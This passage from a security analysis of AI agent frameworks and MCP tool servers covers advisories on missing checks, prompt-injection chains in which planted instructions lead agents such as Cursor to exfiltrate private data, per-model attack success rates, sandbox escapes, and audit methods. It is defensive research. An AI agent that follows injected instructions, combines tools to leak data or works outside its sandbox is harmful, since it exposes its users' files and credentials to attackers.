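| Container sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text that the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
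| Three other components | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 critical flaws and 47 of high severity. But the adapters are the best place to study repeated mistakes, because all 15 had to determine who had sent a message.

Messaging services usually give each account a permanent ID and a name that the user can change. In 13 advisories, adapters accepted the changeable name as proof of identity. If an owner allowed "alice" to use the agent through Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone there could gain access by changing their display name to "alice". The developers fixed this adapter by making it compare only the permanent ID. They made the same change for Telegram and added a tool that replaces the usernames in an owner's settings with the matching IDs.

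Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a shared function for identifying senders, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws, but this is true only if the function used the permanent ID. The Nextcloud Talk code deliberately accepted both kinds of identifier, and a shared function that did the same would have given every adapter the flaw. The surer benefit of shared code is that one report and one patch can fix every adapter that uses it.

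The argument is more convincing for a second group of 10 advisories, which concern webhooks. A webhook is a request that a messaging service sends to OpenClaw, for instance when a message arrives. Some adapters did not verify the cryptographic signature that proves where a request came from, so an outsider could forge requests. Others skipped the check when a request seemed to come from the same machine or through a proxy. The patches made the check unconditional. Running the same tests on every adapter could have caught these flaws before release, because it is easy to test whether an adapter rejects an unsigned request.

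The counts of 13 and 10 come from the smaller February sample, in which 35 advisories concerned adapters. Identity errors were 37% of those, but the share among all 119 adapter advisories could be quite different. The paper also attributes "the same logical error" to all 35, although 12 concern leaked credentials or injected text.

OpenClaw's gateway code had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In two places, the software accepted an address for the gateway without checking that it belonged to the owner, and could therefore send the gateway's access token to an attacker. The developers had to patch both places. One now ignores the supplied address, and the other compares it with a list of approved addresses.

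### Anthropic's Git server

One tool may skip a check that most of the others pass through. Anthropic's reference Git server is an MCP server that lets agents use Git, which tracks changes to files. Most of its tools first opened an existing repository (a folder whose history Git tracks) and failed if there was none. The server ran the `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, before reaching that step.

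According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, `git_init` accepted any file system path without validating it. A misled agent could therefore turn a private folder into a repository. The other tools would then accept the folder and could read its files into the model's context.

Most Git commands need an existing repository to work on. This requirement happened to keep them out of other folders, though it was probably never meant as a safeguard. A tool that creates repositories could not meet the requirement, so it needed its own limit on where it could work, and nobody had written one.

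The server also had a `--repository` option that was supposed to restrict it to one repository. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains that the server did not compare the paths in later tool calls with the path the owner had set, so an agent could use the tools on any other repository the server could reach. This flaw affected more than one tool, but it was easy to miss because the owner had good reason to think the restriction worked.

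A third flaw was in the tool that compares versions of files. The tool passed an argument to Git without checking whether Git would treat it as a command-line option, so a caller could overwrite files.

The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories. Months later, in December 2025, they made the server enforce the `--repository` option. Before running any Git operation, the server now resolves the permitted and requested paths, including any symbolic links, and confirms that the requested path is within the permitted one. This applies complete mediation within the server, and a tool added later should be subject to the same check. OSV's record lists both 2025.12.17 and 2025.12.18 as the fixed version, so the later one is the safer choice.

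#### Using the Git and Filesystem servers together

The flaws were more dangerous when an agent also had Anthropic's Filesystem server. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings. The Git server could create a repository and the Filesystem server could write that repository's settings, so an attacker who misled an agent with both servers could run code on the user's computer.

In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata, the security company that found the flaws, writes that they work on any configuration. That is true only of reading and deleting files. Running code required a second tool that could write files, which was not rare because many programming assistants had one of their own.

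Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, a label for reports that call for no immediate fix. Anthropic reopened the case a month later, after Cyata showed that an attacker could run code, and accepted it in September. The severity of the flaws was hard to judge from the Git server alone, which may be why the first report got little attention.

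### A file-transfer helper in Semantic Kernel

A tool can also lack a check because nobody meant it to be a tool. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, has a plugin that lets the model run Python code in a remote sandbox on Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host (the machine that runs the agent) move files into and out of the sandbox.

In the .NET version, the download helper carried a label that offers a function to the model as a tool, which Microsoft calls an accident. The label let the model choose where on the host to save a file, and the helper did not check the path. An attacker who misled the agent could have it save a harmful program in a folder of programs that Windows runs at sign-in, and so take over the host. The sandbox limited the Python code, but the helper ran outside it.

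Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the helper. It also added a path check for developers who call the function from their own code. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists 1.70.0 as the fixed version, but Microsoft treats versions before 1.71.0 as vulnerable. For users who could not update, NVD recommended a filter that allows file transfers only to and from approved paths.

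The mistaken label explains why the model could call the download helper, but not why the helper lacked a path check. The helper's author probably expected only developers to call it. Developers normally choose the path themselves, so a check may have seemed unnecessary. That assumption failed once the model could choose the path.

The upload helper had a similar flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a misled agent could copy private keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added path checks for uploads too, but developers have to turn them on.

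### Langflow's incomplete repairs

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, which it can offer to other programs as MCP tools. Its automatic login feature gives anyone who connects full control as a superuser, without a password. The code included a warning that the feature "should only be used in development environments", but it was on by default until October 2026.

According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), any caller who could reach a Langflow server could get a superuser token that lasted 365 days. IBM (2026) warned in another bulletin that a caller could take over the server by combining this token with a function that runs submitted code. IBM published both bulletins on 2 July and recommended version 1.10.1 as the fix.

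An IBM bulletin of 28 October describes one Langflow flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). The bulletin covers every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. Trent (2026) reports in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier repairs had shortened the life of the token but still let anonymous callers obtain one. If so, the developers had limited how long an intruder could stay but had not added the missing login.

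Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, requires users to sign in by default. According to Langflow's *release notes*, owners must set a superuser password. IBM offered no workaround for servers that could not be updated.

*Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes a flaw in Langflow versions up to 1.10.1 that could leave a superuser account with its publicly known default password even after the owner turned automatic login off. Langflow was supposed to delete the account at that point, but did not if anyone had already used it.

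#### Other checks that missed a path

Langflow had fixed one path and missed another before. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langflow package* describes an earlier patch that added authentication to one function that ran code, while a public function for building workflows still ran code from anonymous callers. By July 2026 the public function had an incomplete block list. IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) covers that flaw, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* covers three more examples from August.

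| Existing check | What it missed | Possible result | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block list for public workflows | Several components that run code | Anonymous callers run code on the server | 1.10.2 |
| API key for MCP projects | Projects with the default setting, "none" | Anonymous callers act as superuser | 1.11.2 |
| Ownership check on the current function for building workflows | Older functions that still worked | Users run other people's private workflows | 1.11.2 |
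| Guard against requests to internal addresses | Connections to model providers | Users send requests to internal services | 1.11.2 |

IBM describes the API key flaw as the result of an incomplete earlier repair. The flaws in the last two rows are more like the one in the Git server, because a check existed but some code did not go through it. For the older functions, the developers protected the new version but left the old one running, so a gap can affect old tools as well as new ones.

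Block lists are especially likely to leave gaps, because whoever writes one must think of every dangerous case. Semantic Kernel had a second flaw of this kind. Its search tool inserted the model's search term into a line of Python code and ran it. The developers had blocked a list of risky names, but Microsoft's researchers found others that let an attacker run commands on the host. Version 1.39.4 instead allows only the operations that a search filter needs.

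Narrow repairs have accumulated in OpenClaw's rules for approving commands. Between 22 and 24 February 2026, the developers patched three flaws that let forbidden commands through. The flaws were reported and patched separately, but all three came from the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text. Each patch dealt with one way of disguising a command without changing that assumption.

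### Incentives, workload and convenience

These causes describe how a check came to be missing, but not why developers let it happen. They may have had little reason to care, been busy with other work, or preferred software that is easy to use. The patches offer some evidence about each explanation.

#### Weak incentives

Users notice new features sooner than missing checks, so developers may gain little from careful security work. OpenClaw partly fits this account. It received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of becoming popular, before it had a mature process for handling security reports.

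Weak incentives should affect a whole product, so they do not explain well why one tool has a check and another in the same product lacks it. Langflow's developers cared enough to write an ownership check for one function, yet left the older functions without it. Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic also have reputations to protect and staff who work on security. Incentives may better explain differences between products, or how long a known flaw stays open.

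#### Too much work

Several of the repairs were small, which suggests that developers didn't leave out these checks to save work. OpenClaw's developers fixed the Nextcloud Talk adapter by deleting the comparison with display names. Microsoft removed one label to stop the model from calling the download helper. The Git server's maintainers deleted `git_init`.

Other repairs needed much more code. OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking whether they exposed the host. Anyone who could change the settings could give the agent control of Docker, and through it the whole machine. The patch added 691 lines and removed six. The amount of work involved might explain why nobody had written the check earlier.

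The number of lines also understates the work a repair takes, because stricter checks can lock out existing users. This is why OpenClaw's developers had to write the tool that converts Telegram usernames. People who run Langflow have to back up their data and prepare their accounts for password login before they update.

Time pressure may explain narrow repairs better than it explains the original gaps. OpenClaw received 150 advisories in the last 12 days of February, while its developers were still merging patches for the first wave. A developer under that pressure might well fix only the reported path and move on to the next report.

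#### Deliberate convenience

Convenience best explains OpenClaw's identity errors and Langflow's automatic login. Before the patch, one of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that a Telegram username was enough to let someone on an allow list use the agent. The developers later reversed the test's expected result. In the adapter for the phone service Twilio, the exception to signature checking was an option that the documentation called "less secure".

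A developer can choose a convenient feature without understanding its risk. Suwansathit and colleagues think that the Nextcloud Talk developers knowingly accepted names but did not consider that other people could adopt them. Langflow's developers had less excuse because their own code contained the warning.

Convenience does not explain every case. Microsoft says it exposed the download helper by accident. The Git server's `--repository` option existed only to restrict the agent, so leaving it unenforced did not make the server easier to use for anyone who had set it.

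The best remedy therefore differs by case. Automatic login needed a safer default, and a shared function with the same default would not have helped. The identity errors needed both a better rule and a single place to apply it. Reviewing the list of functions the model could call would have been a simple safeguard for the download helper, since the mistake was visible there.

### What advisory counts leave out

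Advisories cannot show how common each cause is, because the flaws they report depend on where people look. Several of the flaws in this section became public because a company or research group chose to study one product.

OpenClaw's advisory counts changed quickly as more people examined it. In the February sample, the rules for approving commands had the most advisories. By April they ranked third, behind the gateway and the adapters, although their count had risen from 46 to 77. Some of this change may reflect new code, but a shift in researchers' attention could produce the same pattern. Three components went from no advisories to a total of six, and Suwansathit and colleagues warn against treating such low numbers as a sign of safety.

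The size of a component matters too. The 119 adapter advisories covered 15 adapters, about eight each, while the 121 gateway advisories concerned a single central component. Without knowing how much code each contains and how long people spent examining it, nobody can tell which developers made mistakes more often. The number of advisories also depends on how flaws are reported. One wrong assumption about command text produced three advisories, but it might have produced only one if the researchers had reported the flaws together.

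Advisories are also poor evidence against varying safeguards with risk, because nobody files one when a harmless tool lacks a sandbox. A collection of advisories will therefore contain many dangerous omissions and almost no sensible ones, even if most differences between tools are sensible.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what OpenClaw's users and developers reported on Reddit and GitHub. They found 162 relevant posts among more than 25,000 on Reddit and kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues labeled as security problems. The reports contained 521 examples of 59 types of weakness, most often in access control, the protection of sensitive data, the handling of injected input and the safe execution of code.

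Many of the Reddit posts are about how people set up their own agents. In one post, the owner had exposed the gateway, turned off the sandbox and stored credentials in plain text. These gaps may be just as dangerous as a flaw in the code, but they seldom lead to an advisory because the developers have nothing to patch. However, Akhond and colleagues treated the posts as reports and did not confirm that each weakness was real.

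Their selection could also have missed posts. Two language models discarded most of the posts before any person read them. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes. But a sample of 200 cannot rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, which would mean roughly 350 missed posts, more than twice the number they kept.

### Checking the sibling tools after each repair

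Researchers could learn more by examining every sibling of a repaired tool, that is, every other tool in the product that accepts the same kind of input or can reach the same resource. For example, the upload helper in Semantic Kernel is a sibling of the download helper.

Suppose a product has 20 tools that accept file paths, and an advisory reports that one of them lacks a path check. The advisory would look the same however many of the other 19 have the check. If all of them have it, the gap is probably an isolated mistake. If 15 of them also lack it, the developers probably have no shared code for it or never considered the danger.

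For each sibling, researchers would record whether it had the check before the repair, whether it has it afterward, and whether the check is in shared code. They would also note when the developers added the tool and whether they meant the model to call it. The four causes would leave different patterns:

| Cause | Expected pattern among siblings |
|---|---|
| No shared code | Tools with their own version of the check fail more often than tools that use a common one |
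| Skipped check | Gaps cluster in tools that are newer, older or different in purpose from those the check was written for |
| Helper exposed by mistake | The model can call functions that the developers did not intend as tools |
| Narrow repair | Siblings with the same flaw remain open after the patch |

The same records would help test the explanations based on incentives, workload and convenience. If convenience is the main reason, gaps should be most common where a check would bother users, as a login does; if workload is, where a check takes a lot of code. Weak incentives would produce large differences between products but smaller ones between sibling tools.

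The researchers would need to choose products regardless of how many advisories they have, and spend similar time on each tool. Reviewers should not know which tool the original report concerned, or they may examine it more closely than the others. Advisories leave out tools that lack a check for a good reason, so the study should include those too.

A study would have to follow each product for several months after the first patch to distinguish a narrow repair from a complete but slow one. The Git server's maintainers removed `git_init` in September 2025 but did not enforce the `--repository` option until December. A study that ended in October would have recorded a narrow repair and missed the December change that completed it.

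## Whether one unprotected tool undoes the protection of the others

One view is that a missing check on one tool endangers the whole agent, because attackers will look for the weakest tool. The opposing view is that a weak tool matters little if it can reach nothing valuable. For example, a timetable server without a login gives strangers only train times.

Each view fits some agents, depending mainly on whether the weak tool shares files, credentials, a network or the model's context with the other tools.

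### What tools share

Shared files can let one tool undo the protection of another. If an agent can edit the framework's settings with its file writer, it can be misled into turning off the sandbox that confines the shell. Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers were dangerous together for a similar reason.

When several tools log in to the same account, a weakness in one can expose the others. Suppose the office assistant's calendar and email tools share a token that covers both services. Anyone who steals the token through the calendar tool can send emails without triggering the approval prompt, because the prompt is part of the agent and the thief can use the email service directly.

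A shared network matters because a company's internal services often accept requests from other machines on the same network. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, warns that an attacker who controls one server can reach internal systems through it. It cites Docker's finding that 33% of tools allow unrestricted network access.

The model's context is probably the hardest of these to divide. Results from every tool normally go into the same context, so text from an unimportant tool can influence a call to an important one. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, points out that OpenClaw's model handles untrusted content in the same security domain as the component that runs tools with full system privileges. An injected instruction can also make the agent edit its own memory files, so the attack survives a restart.

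Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, argue that the severity of OpenClaw's risks depends on how its owner runs it, including whether several people share it, whether outsiders can message it, whether it has third-party skills and whether it can use sensitive accounts.

### How acceptable tools combine

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for agents that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains. Each ability can come from a different tool. A web fetcher brings in a page with hidden instructions, a file reader opens a private document, and an email sender sends the document to the attacker. A reviewer who examined any one of these tools alone could reasonably approve it.

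*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) turns this idea into rules for skills. It lists ten combinations of abilities that should trigger a warning, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The rules cover only what the skills can do. The researchers test separately whether untrusted text reaches the agent, because that depends on how people use it.

Harmless results can also become harmful when combined. *MCP-38* gives the example of an agent that collects a person's name, location and schedule from separate sources. These details may not be sensitive alone, but together they show where to find the person.

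An attacker needs every step of a chain to work, so blocking any one step stops the attack. If no tool can open the private document, a carelessly configured email sender can't leak it. But when several tools can perform the same step, that step is only as well protected as the weakest of them. In the office assistant, a strict check on email recipients would not prevent a leak if the calendar could still send invitations to anyone. The weakest-tool view therefore holds for tools that can replace each other, but not for tools that an attacker must use in sequence. A tool that runs any command is a special case because it may be able to perform every step alone.

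### How risk grows with the number of servers

Suppose each server an owner adds has the same independent chance, p, of making the setup vulnerable. The chance that a given server doesn't make it vulnerable is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n servers makes it vulnerable is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the setup is vulnerable is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.2, the results look much like those of a 2025 study by Pynt, a company that sells API security software. *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, by Pynt co-founder Golan Yosef, examined 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. Yosef judged whether each accepted input from untrusted sources, such as emails or scraped web pages, and whether it offered a sensitive action, such as running code or writing files. About 13% accepted untrusted input, 72% offered a sensitive action and 9% did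 both. Pynt counts a server as high-risk if it does both, and a combination of servers as risky if one supplies the untrusted input and another the action.

| Servers | Formula with p = 0.2 | Pynt's figures | Random choice, using Pynt's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 49% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 92% | 75% |

The last column shows how often a random set of n servers would include both traits. The formula is 1 − 0.87^n − 0.28^n + 0.24^n, where 0.87 is the share of servers that don't accept untrusted input, 0.28 is the share without a sensitive action, and 0.24 is the share with neither trait.

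The simple formula fits Pynt's figures fairly well for two or more servers, but not for one. Assuming that servers are chosen at random fits the figure for one server but gives results well below Pynt's for larger combinations. A random pair has only a 24% chance of including a server that accepts untrusted input, so under Pynt's definition it could not be vulnerable 36% of the time. Pynt may have studied combinations that people actually use, or made assumptions that its public summaries leave out. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that also gives the figure for five servers, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula or method.

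Pynt's percentages describe setups with a risky combination of abilities, not setups that attackers have broken into. VentureBeat reported the result for ten servers as a "92% probability of exploitation", which is a much stronger claim. An agent can have all the abilities an attack requires and never encounter an attack, or encounter one that its model ignores.

#### Why independence is doubtful

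Owners choose servers for a purpose, so risky combinations may be more common than if they picked servers at random. Someone who automates customer support, for example, probably wants servers that read messages and servers that act on them.

Shared settings can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all owners isolate their servers so well that the servers add no risk, while each server the other owners add has a 40% chance of making the setup vulnerable. The average chance per server is still 20%, but only about 50% of setups with ten servers would be vulnerable, compared with 89% if every server had an independent 20% chance.

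The risk from one server also depends on which others are connected. A server that sends email may add little risk until the owner connects a tool that reads private files, so no single value of p describes its risk.

### Parasites in the Toolchain

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories and looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model screened the tools' descriptions and human reviewers checked its judgments, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then ran these tools in Cursor, a programming assistant, and confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools collected.

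About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where the researchers could not easily register, and others needed complex software or failed to run reliably. The drop from 5,666 to 1,062 therefore doesn't mean that the rest are safe.

Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, but only two had all three abilities, so most complete chains would need several servers. Five servers chosen at random from this collection would supply all three abilities about 4% of the time, and ten servers would do so about 21% of the time. These figures are far below Pynt's, partly because Zhao and colleagues required three abilities and confirmed each by running the tool. The figures are probably too low for real agents, since many frameworks already include a file reader and a web fetcher.

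#### Testing complete chains

Zhao and colleagues next built ten chains, mostly from popular tools, and tried each ten times. They planted instructions in outside content, then made a routine request that led Cursor to read it. They counted an attempt as a success if private data reached them.

Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The best chain worked eight times. The one that always failed combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. Chains tended to work better when their tools had related purposes, perhaps because the next call then seemed less out of place.

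None of these attacks depended on a flaw in any single tool. The researchers assumed that every server was secure when used alone, so repairing tools one by one would not have stopped the attacks. They blame the attacks on two missing safeguards: a separation between outside text and the model's decisions about tools, and a limit on what the agent may access for each task.

The choice of model made a large difference. The researchers tried one chain with several models in up to five programs. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 followed the planted instructions in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. Newer models may resist these prompts at least as well, but the researchers used three fixed styles of prompt, and a real attacker can adapt. Zero successes in 75 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

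The tests ran with automatic approval turned on. A user who read each request might have stopped some of the attacks, but many experienced users also turn on automatic approval.

### The AgentSploit survey

*1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (Blanco, October 2026), a survey of 28 MCP servers written in Python, found many more risky combinations within single servers. It analyzed their source code with AgentSploit, an open-source security testing program. Of the servers' 1,384 tools, 239 took in outside content, 384 performed consequential actions and 59 did both. Half of the servers offered both kinds of tool.

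The survey's results probably differ from Zhao and colleagues' in large part because its test was looser. The survey sorted tools by their names and arguments. A tool called "search" counted as taking in outside content, even if it searched only the owner's files, and a tool with an argument called "query" counted as performing an action, even if it changed nothing. A harmless search tool could therefore easily count as both.

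The method could also miss risky tools. Three of the 28 servers register their tools in their own way, and the count includes none of those tools. With so few servers, the 50% is at best a rough estimate for Python servers in general.

AgentSploit's *Offensive security framework for AI agents and MCP servers* describes a path between two tools as a "testable hypothesis". AgentSploit confirms a path by sending marked text through an agent and checking whether the mark appears in the second tool's arguments. The survey's counts come from source code, so they show possible paths rather than successful attacks.

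### From possible attacks to actual harm

Many possible routes turn out not to work or can't be confirmed. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) scanned 15,452 repositories of MCP servers for dangerous data flows. Researchers reviewed only the highest-risk results by hand, which produced candidates on 424 servers, and confirmed vulnerabilities on 87 of them, about one in five.

Researchers have nonetheless shown that some combinations work. Pynt describes one agent that ran terminal commands after receiving a crafted Slack message and another that ran code because of an email. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Tenet found a way to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code. These findings show that such attacks are possible, but not whether criminals use them or how often they would succeed.

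In the clearest example of harm in these sources, a single tool was enough. According to VentureBeat, someone added a line of code to postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email, and that line secretly copied every outgoing message to the attacker. Safeguards on the agent's other tools would have made no difference, because this tool already handled valuable data and could send it out. VentureBeat gives no count of victims.

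### Measuring the effect of one tool

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much one bad server endangers an agent. The researchers gave an attacker control of one server and varied the total number of servers the agent used.

| Servers in total | Successful attacks | Attacks that spread to other servers' operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
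| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

Only one server was hostile throughout, so the increase came from the access that the others added. This supports the view that a weak tool is a greater risk when it can reach more tools and data. But nearly half of the attacks succeeded with no other server present, and a hostile server is a harsher test than one whose developer forgot a check.

The same researchers tried telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the success rate of attacks across servers only from 61.3% to 47.2%, while their proposed change to the protocol lowered it to 8.7%.

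A more direct experiment would keep the agent, tools and tasks fixed and change the protection of one tool at a time. Researchers would start with every tool protected, remove the safeguards from one, and count the successful attacks. They would then protect one tool and leave the rest unprotected. If an agent is only as safe as its weakest tool, removing the safeguards from any tool should raise the attack success rate almost to that of an unprotected agent. If the effect depends on access, the rate should rise only for tools that share something valuable with the others. Repeating the test with separate credentials for the weak tool, and then with a separate context, would show which kind of sharing causes the damage.

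Changing one tool at a time can mislead when two tools can do the same job. Suppose an attacker can send stolen data through either the email sender or the calendar, with these invented results:

| Email sender | Calendar | Successful attacks per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Unprotected | 30 |
| Protected | Unprotected | 30 |
| Unprotected | Protected | 30 |
| Protected | Protected | 0 |

Researchers who protected only one tool at a time would conclude that neither safeguard helped, even though the two together stop every attack. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, warn of a related mistake in tests of layered defenses. Researchers can misjudge a stage's value if they switch it off and count the lost detections, because its contribution depends on which inputs the other stages send it.

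Researchers should test combinations of safeguards and let the attacker look for a new route each time. An agent with five tools has 32 possible arrangements of protected and unprotected tools. Distinguishing a 5% attack success rate from a 10% rate takes about 435 attempts per arrangement at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, or nearly 14,000 attempts in all. Researchers could reduce that number by first testing the tools that can replace each other, since they learn least about those by changing one safeguard at a time.

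## Whether audits can find the gaps

The office assistant's coverage table was easy to fill in because the assistant is invented. The owner of a real agent has to find out which tools lack a safeguard, and may not know about every tool. An audit can help with both problems, but current methods often give conflicting results about what is missing.

### Auditing an agent step by step

A coverage audit has six steps:

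1. List every tool the model can call and every helper process the framework starts, such as hooks and local MCP servers.
2. Record the files, network addresses and accounts that each one can reach.
3. Decide which safeguards each one needs, and note the reason for leaving any out.
4. Find the setting or code that enforces each safeguard.
5. Try a harmless action that the safeguard should refuse.
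6. Repeat these steps whenever a tool, setting or software version changes.

The list of tools should come from the running agent, because its design documents may be incomplete. Microsoft's developers never meant Semantic Kernel's download helper to be a tool, so a list of planned tools would have left it out.

Auditors need to find the code that acts on a check's warnings, because a check can exist without stopping anything. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested five frameworks in which one component looked for injected instructions. By default, the frameworks only logged its warnings and let the agent continue. The chance of stopping an attack is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that the framework acts on the warning, so a check that detects 90% of attacks stops none if the framework never acts. When the researchers made the frameworks halt after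 a warning, the share of successful attacks fell from 48.3% to 10.8%.

Claude Code's documentation includes a good example of a harmless test. The user asks Claude to create an empty file called `sandbox-probe` in their home directory, where sandboxed commands normally can't write. If the file appears and the user hasn't made that directory writable, the command ran without the sandbox's limits. The user should then delete the file and check that the sandbox is on and the packages it needs are installed.

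The test is easy to get wrong. Commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox, so the user has to ask Claude to run the command. If the user then approves a request from Claude to retry it outside the sandbox, the file will appear even though the sandbox worked.

This test covers one limit on one tool. An auditor would need similar tests for reading files and reaching the network. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox, so they would need separate tests. For the office assistant, the owner could ask the agent to email a spare address that is not an approved recipient.

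Software can repeat such tests automatically. The open-source project claude-sandbox has a command that runs checks and attempted escapes against its own sandbox around Claude Code. According to the project's *Verification checks*, the command reports an error if any check fails or any escape succeeds, so developers can use it to stop an automated build. This catches a safeguard that an update has broken, but only if somebody has already written a test for it.

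#### A table of OpenClaw's defenses

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) includes something close to a coverage table for a real agent, OpenClaw. It lists 14 parts of the agent, based on its February 2026 code, and records any allow list, runtime isolation and security analysis for each.

Twenty-three of the 42 cells had entries. Six of those entries refer to a formal verification (a mathematical proof about the software) whose repository is no longer public, so its details are unknown. Only the tools and the file system had all three kinds of defense.

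The table lists which defenses exist, but some of them may be turned off. For example, it lists a container sandbox for sessions, but Eykholt and colleagues note that OpenClaw's main session runs outside the sandbox by default. An empty cell isn't necessarily a gap, because the researchers did not decide which defenses each part needs.

### How a coverage score can mislead

Suppose an agent has ten tools that each need one safeguard, and only the shell lacks it. Coverage is 90%, although the shell may be able to do everything the other nine tools can. Weighting each tool by the harm it could do, with 20 for the shell and 1 for each of the others, lowers coverage to 9/29, or 31%.

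The weights are a matter of judgment, and the score depends heavily on them. With a weight of 5 for the shell, coverage would be 64%, and with a weight of 50 it would be 15%. An owner who reports a weighted score should also report the weights and the list of gaps. Even good weights can't represent the risk from tools that are dangerous only in combination, such as Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers.

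Untested safeguards also make coverage uncertain. If nobody has tested the shell's sandbox, the weighted coverage is either 31% or 100%, and an auditor who assumes the sandbox works will report the higher figure. Marking the safeguard as unknown is more honest. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to checking an agent's records against a policy. The verdict can be "comply", "violate" or undecidable, and a policy is undecidable if the record lacks a detail the policy depends on.

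Nian and colleagues also show that a safeguard can cover every action and still be of little use. A log might record each call to a database but omit the query and the result. It would score 100% for coverage, yet an auditor could not tell what the agent had read. They therefore measure the share of actions in the log separately from the share of necessary details that the log preserves.

### How ToFu turns tool descriptions into tests

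An automated audit needs to determine what each tool should refuse. Ananto and colleagues built a program, ToFu, that works this out from the description each tool supplies to the model. If an argument is described as "a path within the workspace", for instance, the tool should not open files anywhere else.

ToFu first reads the tool's name, description and arguments. A language model then selects relevant checks from a fixed set of 74. For some checks, it also specifies how the tool should respond to a bad input, such as by returning an error or an empty list. The model writes about 11 starting inputs per tool, and ToFu varies them, favoring variations that reach new parts of the code. This technique, called fuzzing, can try thousands of inputs. ToFu tested each tool for 60 seconds.

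ToFu decides whether a tool has failed without using the language model. If the server is written in Python, ToFu records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts, and fixed code compares these with what the check allows. ToFu can't observe JavaScript servers from inside, so for those it mostly looks for tools that report success on an input they should have rejected. It found the flaw in the web page screenshot tool this way when the tool returned a picture of a local file instead of an error.

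#### From 13,875 records to 253 bugs

Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records of MCP projects. They kept those with at least ten GitHub stars, code in Python or JavaScript, and at least one recognizable tool, which left 1,404. They could install 482 of these and get a list of tools from each. In 273 of the 482, at least one tool call succeeded.

ToFu reported 508 possible bugs on 147 servers. The researchers reproduced them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left the 253 verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers. There are more affected tools than bugs because some bugs affected several tools.

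| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Tool repeats dangerous input in its output | 115 |
| Tool reaches files outside its permitted folder | 64 |
| Input can forge or corrupt log entries | 58 |
| Server sends requests to addresses it should refuse | 7 |
| Tool leaks data | 5 |
| Input can run operating system commands | 3 |
| Tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

The bugs in the first and third rows make up 68% of the total and are mostly less serious than the others. An attacker could therefore take control or read private files on far fewer than the 118 servers counted.

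#### Three affected tools out of twelve

The 118 affected servers had about three affected tools each (343/118), and the 273 servers listed about 12 tools each (3,405/273). This suggests that a typical affected server has three tools without a check and nine with it, which would be strong evidence that protection is uneven within servers.

The data do not support that conclusion, because ToFu never tested many of the tools. In three later runs on the same servers, it executed only about 1,500 of the 3,405 listed tools each time, or five to six per server. The 343 affected tools are about 23% of that number, compared with 10% of all listed tools. The 23% is approximate because the verified bugs came from several rounds of testing.

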